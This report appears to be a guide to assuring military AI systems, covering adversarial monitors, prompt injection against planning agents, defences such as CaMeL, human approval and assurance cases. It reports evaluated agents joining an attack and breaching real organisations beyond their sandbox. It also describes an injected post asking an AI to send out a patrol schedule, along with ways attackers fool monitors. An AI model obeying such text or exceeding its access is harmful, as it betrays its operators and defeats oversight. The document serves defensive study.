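| Switches as soon as the possible states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any possible state is near the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but with out-of-date states | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The fourth monitor is the best of these in theory. It stays safe no matter how many channels are corrupt, as long as the true state is always among the states it considers, and it interrupts the network less than the third does. The 2q condition adds availability, meaning that the monitor does not have to interrupt a system well within its limits. The second monitor also stayed safe in this run, but it lacks the fourth's guarantee.

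A monitor that reads only messages from AI agents has no protected channel. Al-Eryani tested one that scores how well each agent's reports match what the others expect. When one agent was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under his attack, every agent drew the correct conclusion from false data, so their reports agreed. No score fell below 0.48, even though the system left the safe set by a wide margin.

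His exact condition assumes a linear system, noiseless measurements, no reaction delay and an attacker who controls the same channels throughout. An attacker who keeps switching channels can defeat some designs that would withstand one who stays on the same channels. The attack also requires a precise model of the system. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1 per cent, the false readings revealed the attack in 92 per cent of trials. This paper and the one by Wan and colleagues are recent preprints, so other researchers have had little time to check them. The rule for identical trackers follows from simple counting and does not depend on either paper.

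### When there is no safe fallback

Braking is a good fallback for the patrol drone because a hovering drone harms nobody. The air-defence system has no harmless fallback. If its monitor blocks an interceptor and the approaching object is a missile, the missile may kill people on the base.

Wan and colleagues prove a second theorem that applies to this choice. Suppose the monitor should allow the system to fire at a bomber but not at the jammed airliner. Let u be the chance that it allows firing at the bomber, and let α be the chance that it allows firing at the airliner. Let δ measure how different the evidence is in the two cases, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. Then

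α ≥ u − δ.

If δ is 0.3, a monitor that allows firing at 90 per cent of bombers will also allow firing at 60 per cent or more of airliners. A better monitor cannot avoid this, because the limit comes from the evidence. The base can only obtain better evidence, choose an action that is acceptable whether the aircraft is a bomber or an airliner, or accept one of the two errors.

Acting earlier can help with the first two. Suppose the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, a call to civilian air traffic control takes three minutes, and the interceptor must launch while the aircraft is at least 10 kilometres away. The aircraft covers 45 kilometres during the call, so the base must start the call by the time the aircraft is 55 kilometres away. The base can also challenge the aircraft by radio and send its own people to shelters, which is reasonable whatever the aircraft turns out to be. But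 if the opponent flies low and the radar first detects the aircraft at 30 kilometres, the base is already outside its recoverable set, meaning it can no longer guarantee both that it will not shoot down an airliner and that it will not be bombed.

An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose. Al-Eryani's best monitor prevents an unsafe state, but an attacker who can push the system to the trigger point can still make it switch to the fallback whenever he likes. At the base, he could corrupt enough trackers to make the patrol drone hover and then send someone across the part of the border it was meant to watch. If the air-defence system holds fire whenever its sensors disagree, he could make them disagree just before his missiles arrive.

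Engineers should therefore assume that the opponent can trigger the fallback, and estimate the harm it would do if triggered at the worst possible moment and kept active for as long as the opponent could manage. The red team should try to trigger it and report what resources it needed to succeed and how long the system took to recover. A monitor that never lets the drone cross the border may still fail this test if a cheap jammer can ground the drone every night.

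If holding fire would be intolerable, the base needs a fallback that can still defend it. A simple program could fire only at objects that are inside a fixed area and travelling faster than any airliner. Engineers could verify that rule by conventional methods. The program would stop some missiles but not bombers or slow drones, so the commander would have to decide whether those gaps were acceptable. A crew could handle the remaining cases if it had enough time and independent information.

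A safe fallback is even harder to find for some decisions. If a government lets an AI system decide whether to put its forces on alert, it may lose them to a first strike when the monitor blocks an alert, but allowing the alert may provoke its rival. The monitor could, for example, let the system warn commanders and request more surveillance but not move weapons. Someone else would then have to decide what to do with the weapons, with the same ambiguous evidence and less time.

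## Language-model agents that read hostile text

Staff who have to act quickly on ambiguous evidence may turn to an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a search of intelligence reports, a messaging service or a patrol schedule. The agent reads what it finds, makes a plan and can carry out the steps itself. Some of what it reads comes from the opponent, through intercepted messages, public posts, captured documents or emails sent to the base.

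Hostile text can give a language model a new task, whereas a false radar return can make a tracker misjudge an object but cannot change its task. The model receives its standing rules, the user's request and any reports as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from material it should only read. A warning such as "do not obey the following report" only adds text to the sequence. Conventional software can avoid this problem. For example, a program can send a database its command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command.

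Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a web page, an email or a document. People can be manipulated too, but organisations train their staff to resist it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer the agent, and that this takes less effort than deceiving a colleague and is less familiar to defenders.

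### One injected report

Suppose the base has a planning agent that can search reports, read and change the patrol schedule, and send messages. An officer asks it to summarise the week's reports on the northern road. The agent retrieves 30 of them. One is a public post by the opponent, who guessed that the base collects posts about that road. The post contains believable traffic news and a request for any AI system that reads it to send the patrol schedule to an outside address.

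The whole post enters the model's sequence of tokens. If the model takes the sentence as part of its task, it uses the permissions it already has to read the schedule and send it. It then gives the officer a good summary that does not mention the message. The opponent only had to write something the base would collect, without stealing a password or tampering with the model.

The damage depends on the agent's tools. The same post could at worst have made an agent that only writes summaries produce a bad one, but this agent could also have cancelled the night patrol.

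### Twelve published defences

Developers have tried to make models ignore such sentences, or to filter them out first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests usually replayed known attacks or ran a generic search with a small budget.

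Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Their automated attackers tried a text, observed the result and improved the text. More than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most defences. The table gives results for six of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
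| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

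Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive tests favoured the attacker in some ways. For example, the automated search used against the detectors had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have.

More than 500 people also attacked a selection of defences and models in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. The automated search tried a subset of these challenges and succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

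Most individual submissions still failed. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded against any model, compared with up to 11.1 per cent without it. MELON therefore made most models harder to attack, but not impossible. That may be enough against an attacker who gets one try, but an attacker who can publish hundreds of posts needs only one to work. Five of six models had a higher attack success rate with another filter, PromptGuard, than without it. This may reflect who happened to attack which version more than any effect of the filter. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

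### Success rates in public competitions

The largest public test took place in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4 per cent) made an agent break its rules. Attackers repeatedly got every model to show every forbidden behaviour.

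The organisers also calculated success per user session and found that indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 per cent. For forbidden actions, rather than forbidden words or leaks, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively. An agent that collects outside reports and acts on them is exposed to indirect injections.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One try per behaviour triggered 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries triggered nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on other models, especially those from the same developer. A base that has one agent check another's work should therefore not treat the two as independent.

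Gray Swan ran a later competition on indirect injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful act and its final reply gave no sign of it. The agent's log would still show the act, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues consider these logs too long for people to inspect effectively.

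The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

If attempts were independent, an opponent would have a better than 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries at the lowest success rate, or in 27 at the highest. Real opponents may find it harder, because the competition's participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. But a state could spend far longer on one target than the three weeks the competition lasted.

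These models are no longer the newest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, notes that the competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026. Some newer models do very well against fixed attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1 per cent against the older GPT-4.1. They warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones.

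Results also depend on the scoring method. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, a language-model judge classified 19.6 per cent of attacked runs as compromised, while programmed checks classified 15.4 per cent as compromised. The injections also reduced how much of their assigned work the agents completed. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks that the judge marked as complete fell from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent.

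### Fixing the plan before reading the reports

None of these results can guarantee that the next injection will fail. Designers can instead assume that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and limit what the fooled model can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

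Suppose the officer asks the agent to summarise the week's reports on the northern road and send the summary to Captain Reed. A first model, the planner, receives this request and a description of the tools, but never the reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised, looks up Captain Reed's address in the base directory, and sends the summary to that address. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools.

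CaMeL gives the summarising to a second, quarantined model, which reads the reports and can only return text to the interpreter. The opponent's sentence may make this model write a strange summary, but the model cannot send the patrol schedule anywhere, because it has no tools and the program has no step that sends it.

The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits its restrictions. The summary came from the reports, so it is untrusted, and only people who may read every report may read it. If the officer had instead asked the agent to reply to an address given in one of the reports, the quarantined model would extract the address, which the opponent might have chosen. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address taken from an email keeps its untrusted label all the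 way to the message.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its input values and their labels against a written policy, then allows or refuses the call. To protect integrity, the base could forbid any change to the patrol schedule that uses an untrusted value. To protect confidentiality, it could allow a message only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it, a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow". As *SPA* (2026) points out, the guarantee depends on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

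The labels are necessary because separating the two models is not enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which checks its proofs by computer, gives an example in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply. The plan always included sending a reply, so the notes go out with it. With labels and a policy, the interpreter refuses to send the reply. Even then, an attacker who sees only which tool the interpreter refused learns nothing about the notes, but one who can see the contents of refused requests may learn something, so the base needs to protect its error messages as carefully as its emails.

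### The cost in completed tasks

When Peters-Gill and colleagues added the CaMeL defense to agents doing multi-step professional work, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Other tests of CaMeL give different figures. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL completed 49, its policies blocked 26 even though there were no attacks, and the remaining 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

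CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. For the median task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than simple filters.

Much of the loss arises because the planner must write the plan before it sees any tool output. It has to know what form each output will take and allow for whatever the reports might contain, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adjust. The design also cannot handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text. If the officer asks the agent to carry out the order in an attached email, for example, the planner cannot write the steps in advance. That may be a reason to have someone confirm the order before the agent sees it. The strongest models lose less, which suggests that better planners will reduce the loss, but no planner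 can plan steps that are only in the untrusted text.

Another difficulty is the language in which CaMeL writes its plan, a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about the flow of information, and it recommends a simpler language built for security.

### Checking the whole plan, and linking several agents

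CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot detect that a necessary call, such as one warning the patrol, is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. Their program turns the plan into a set of states and the possible moves between them, then uses a formal verifier to check whether the plan follows rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". If the plan breaks a rule, the planner uses the verifier's counterexample to try to repair the plan.

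The checker was tested on seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to cyberattacks. It caught all seven, including one that never disconnected the compromised computer, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what the extra check adds, not how often real plans go wrong. Checking the plan beforehand cannot replace the check at each call, because some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are unknown until the plan runs.

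Further problems appear when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL but without any extra policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained an injected instruction, which the coordinator and the database agent correctly handled as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats every request as trusted. The planner read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent's own guarantee held.

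Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the extra protection reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other extensions, including SafeFlow, which tracks risk labels across agents, and APPA, which searches for a permitted way to continue when a policy blocks the plan.

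All these guarantees assume that an agent can act only through the tools the interpreter controls. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It also reported that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The base should therefore ask for separate evidence that its agent has no other route to the network, including the results of a red team's attempts to find one.

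### False reports that contain no instructions

An opponent can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose the officer asks the planning agent to book a convoy on the northern road, or on the southern road if the reports show that the northern bridge is damaged. The opponent publishes several believable posts claiming that the bridge is damaged. The quarantined model summarises them accurately and the interpreter follows the plan exactly, so the convoy takes the southern road, where the opponent is waiting.

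In branch steering, an attacker chooses between branches that the agent's plan already contains. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are particularly vulnerable, because their plans need many branches for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Their design stops injected instructions from adding actions, but a fake button can still lead the agent down a harmful branch. They tried cross-checking what the model saw against the page's code or a second model, but attackers could get past these checks too.

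*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks for measuring these attacks. They succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 per cent against one protected only by a separate planner and quarantined model. The paper's system, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, tools and values each branch may use. If no trusted source supplies a critical value, such as the account number for a payment, it prompts the user. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97 per cent of the simpler design's performance on ordinary tasks.

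The benchmark behind that result counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, so the result does not cover harm done within those limits. If COBRA limited the convoy to the two roads the officer has approved, the ambush would not count as a successful attack.

The base could forbid any booking that depends on untrusted reports. This would prevent the ambush, but it would also stop the agent from using the reports it is meant to read. Labels record a claim's source, so they can't show whether the claim is true. Dykstra gives an example from cyber defence, where an agent told to reduce alerts may suppress noisy but important ones. Opponents who learn this can hide their activity among the suppressed alerts without giving the agent any instructions.

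Intelligence staff have always had to deal with false reports, and the plan can use some of their methods. It could allow untrusted reports to send the patrol drone to look at the bridge, but not to move the convoy. It could also require agreement between sources that the opponent is unlikely to control together, and count ten posts that repeat one rumour as a single source. The red team should then write false reports that contain no instructions and measure how often the convoy goes where the red team wants. The competitions' success rates don't measure this, because they cover only how often agents obey injected instructions.

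## What human approval adds

An officer who had to approve the convoy before it left might ask why so many posts about a damaged bridge had appeared at once. Armed forces often rely on such approval, and NDTV reports that US policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But as with any safeguard, an assessor should ask how many wrong decisions approval stops.

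### Approval, veto and supervision

If a person approves each act, the system does not act until she agrees. If she has only a veto, the system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless she objects within a set time. A supervisor watches the system's work and can step in or switch it off, but the system does not prompt her before each act.

These arrangements differ most when operators don't respond. If an opponent jams the link to the base's operators, or sends so many drones that the operators fall behind, a system that needs approval holds its fire, while one that allows only a veto shoots. The move towards AI-initiated action in the revised US targeting doctrine would replace approval with a veto or supervision. NDTV reports that the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

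### How much error a reviewer can remove

Let e be the proportion of objects at which the system wrongly recommends firing, and let d be the share of those recommendations that reviewers catch. The remaining error rate is

(1 − d)e.

Suppose the base's system wrongly recommends firing at 10 objects in a million, ten times the commander's limit. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of these errors reduce the rate to one in a million, which meets the limit, but reviewers who catch half reduce it only to five in a million. If d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, really is 0.9, the engineers need about 300,000 error-free trials of the system instead of 3 million.

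With a veto, d also depends on the time allowed. A reviewer who would catch 90 per cent of wrong recommendations, but finishes only half of her reviews in time, has a d of 0.45. A supervisor who is just as good but looks closely at only one act in 20 has a d of 0.045, although she may notice a run of strange decisions and stop the whole system.

The formula assumes that reviewers have evidence the attacker has not also corrupted. Suppose he corrupts it for a share c of the wrong recommendations, and reviewers catch none of those. The remaining rate is then

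(1 − d(1 − c))e.

When d is 0.9 and c is 0.8, 82 per cent of the errors get through. A crew looking at the same false radar track as the system is in roughly this position, however alert it is. The attack has probably also raised e.

Approval also doesn't help when the system misclassifies a missile as a bird, because reviewers never receive a recommendation to intercept it. And reviewers sometimes reject correct recommendations. If they reject one in ten, they let through a tenth of the missiles that the system identified.

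### An experiment with army cadets

There is little evidence about how large d is in practice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence from a military population on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets identified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. A cadet gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and did the same task in 2022.

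In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 per cent of the time. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

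Reviewers can also make mistakes of their own, so the cadets' d is not 92 per cent. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the experiment were about as good, cadets finished with the right answer in roughly 69 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice, and the public in 34 per cent. These are rough estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that a reviewer's skill at the task matters at least as much as her resistance to bad advice.

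Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, and interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is right. The figure looks too high because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. It counts 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds in which, given the design, cadets should have received AI advice.

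Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing", and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still in training. The public made almost no distinction between the two. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but an opponent who finds a weakness that the tests missed will benefit from that trust.

Real reviewers may do worse than the cadets. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' adviser was wrong half the time, while the base's operators would see a wrong recommendation about once in ten years. The experiment also had no attacker and could not measure how often people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

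### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The battery's human crew had decided to fire. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification rules covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew checked for a friendly identification signal and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and it lacked a wider picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

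The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. This suggests that a second officer looking at the same screen probably would not have saved the aircraft, though an independent source of information might have.

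The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and likewise found that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A system that mislabelled one friendly flight in a thousand would have raised about 41 false alarms, more than four for each real attack, and a crew trained mainly to spot missiles would be badly prepared to deal with them.

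People can also die when operators wrongly distrust a system. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The pace of targeting in Iran

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide on one target. In the 2026 war against Iran, according to the commentary site War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude within Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time, which is a different claim.

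A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because many people can review targets in parallel and they may have examined some before the war. The table shows how many reviewers each pace requires if a proper check takes 30 minutes. The figures for pace come from War on the Rocks, and the last is a goal that intelligence officials have stated publicly.

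| Pace | Average interval | Reviewers needed at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds | 104 |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 500 |

Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that, before the war, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 reviewers were working around the clock, one reviewer could spend 29 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, but 72 seconds at 1,000 an hour.

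Review time matters because the reviewers may be more accurate than the software. In the same corps's evaluations, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Analysts could catch many of Maven's mistakes by examining the image themselves, but they can hardly do so if they only have time to read its answer. War on the Rocks notes that these figures predate the war, and nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed.

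Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, none of them listed as a serving officer or official. Their warning is informed opinion. Without figures for the number of reviewers and their review times, neither the witnesses nor the Pentagon can settle the matter in public.

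The hearing followed a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people on the first day of the war. No published official finding establishes what part, if any, AI played. The Pentagon had not released its report on the strike by mid-October, and people familiar with its plans told reporters that it would wait until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to update its targeting intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective, but the account in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* mentions no finding about AI.

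Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. If that was true at Minab, a person approved the strike, and the approval did not make up for the outdated intelligence.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval argue that it becomes a formality as the pace rises. A reviewer with 72 seconds sees what the system displays and has no time to phone anyone or find an older photograph. War on the Rocks adds that language models write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, which may encourage people to defer to them. An organisation can also make approval a formality by policy, in which case the reviewer may serve mainly as someone to blame. Kahn and colleagues note that if staff must follow standing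 procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology.

Defenders of human approval reply that only a person can question the goal itself. An automatic limit compares a proposed act with rules that someone wrote earlier. Suppose the base's rules allow it to fire at any large, radio-silent aircraft within 10 kilometres, and an operator has just heard on the news that a neighbouring president's plane has lost its radio. The system and its monitor would both follow their rules correctly and allow the shot. Only the operator would know that the aircraft might be the president's and that following the rule could be a terrible mistake.

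For human approval to work, the operator needs access to the news, enough time to think about it and the authority to refuse without ruining her career. Few people could question the purpose of a strike if they had to review one every 72 seconds, so a reviewer may be more useful if commanders give her fewer and larger decisions, such as whether a whole class of targets is still legitimate. More automation could also help her. Some targeting experts quoted by NDTV hope that software will compare targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This would help most if the maps came from a source the opponent could not easily edit.

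### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

An approval log cannot show whether reviewers are checking the recommendations. If they approved 999 out of 1,000, the system may be excellent or nobody may be checking. The base also cannot estimate d from experience when a wrong recommendation appears only once in ten years.

A base can insert wrong recommendations on purpose and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using machines that add pictures of weapons to images of real bags. By the formula for failure-free trials, catching 29 seeded errors out of 29 supports a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that d, the probability that reviewers catch an error, is at least 0.9. If reviewers miss one, they need to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim. A claim of 0.99 requires 299 catches without a miss. A base could manage 30 seeded errors a year, which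 is fewer than three a month.

The launcher must be unable to fire on a seeded target, even if a reviewer approves it, and the reviewer must not be able to tell a seed from a real object. She may then mistake a real missile for a test, so the base should also seed correct recommendations and record how often she approves them and how long she takes. Seeding may itself keep her alert, in which case the measured d holds only while the seeding continues.

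The choice of seeds matters more than the number. Obvious mistakes will inflate d. Some seeds should come from the red team and include false data on the reviewer's own screen, to show whether she has any independent way of noticing it. Others should obey every written rule and still be plainly wrong, like the order to fire on the president's plane, to test whether she questions the goal. It would also help to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, as the cadets did, so that the assessor can tell poor skill from too much trust in the system.

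Testers should repeat these tests at different workloads, because an opponent can choose the workload. Suppose operators catch 29 of 30 seeded errors at five alerts an hour, but only 12 at forty alerts an hour. Approval then protects the base on a quiet day, but an opponent can remove most of that protection at any time by sending a few dozen cheap drones to trigger more alerts.

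## Building the assurance case and choosing how much to delegate

By now the base commander may have a count of clean trials, a proof about a small network, a backdoor scan, a red team's report and a figure for how many errors his reviewers catch. An assurance case sets out how each result bears on one claim about the system, and which assumptions must hold for the claim to follow. He cannot average the results into a score because they measure different things.

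### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many assurance cases have the three-part form that Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence, such as a test log, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument is the rule that explains why those facts support the claim. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scheme called Goal Structuring Notation, in which the parts are goals, solutions and strategies.

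To make the general top claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* testable, the base has to fill in the version, the setting, the adversary and the tolerated harm:

> Release 7 of the engagement software, running with the base's current radar and launcher, will wrongly engage a friendly or civilian aircraft no more than once in 100 years of ordinary traffic. An opponent with 20 drones, one radio transmitter and a captured copy of the model cannot cause a wrong engagement within a year.

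A similar claim would cover hostile objects that get through. The release number matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, AI applications often depend on outside suppliers who can update a model without notice.

The engineers next divide the top claim into subclaims that evidence can support directly.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary traffic, the system wrongly engages at most one object per million | 3 million clean trials | The test tracks resemble next year's traffic |
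| The decision network never fires at an object that is moving away | Formal proof | The perception network reports direction correctly |
| Nobody has planted a backdoor that could cause a wrong engagement | Data records, scans and repeated training | No attacker designed a backdoor to evade these checks |
| The named opponent cannot cause a wrong engagement | Red-team results, plotted against effort | The red team was at least as capable as the opponent |
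| The description covers the ways an aircraft could mislead the system | Review by pilots and air traffic controllers | The reviewers thought of the jammed airliner |

A reviewer can check this list by asking whether the top claim could be false even if every subclaim were true. Here it could, because the base might have installed the wrong release. The engineers therefore need another subclaim, with evidence that the installed software is the software they tested.

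### Finding and answering defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as an exercise in which the system fired at a simulated airliner. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as test tracks produced by a simulator that the model's own developer built.

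Suppose a reviewer at the base writes, "One false radio signal could make both the model and the launcher's safety interlock misplace an airliner." The engineers could refute this by showing that the interlock doesn't use radio signals. If it does, they could redesign it and test the new design. They could also narrow the claim by assuming the opponent has no such transmitter, but a claim that leaves out a likely attack is of little use to the commander. If the engineers can't resolve the objection, the commander has to either accept the risk in writing, with his reasons, or refuse to give the system the authority.

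Engineers often record defeaters poorly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." It proposes a card that records which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, how engineers have responded, and whether it is open, mitigated or residual.

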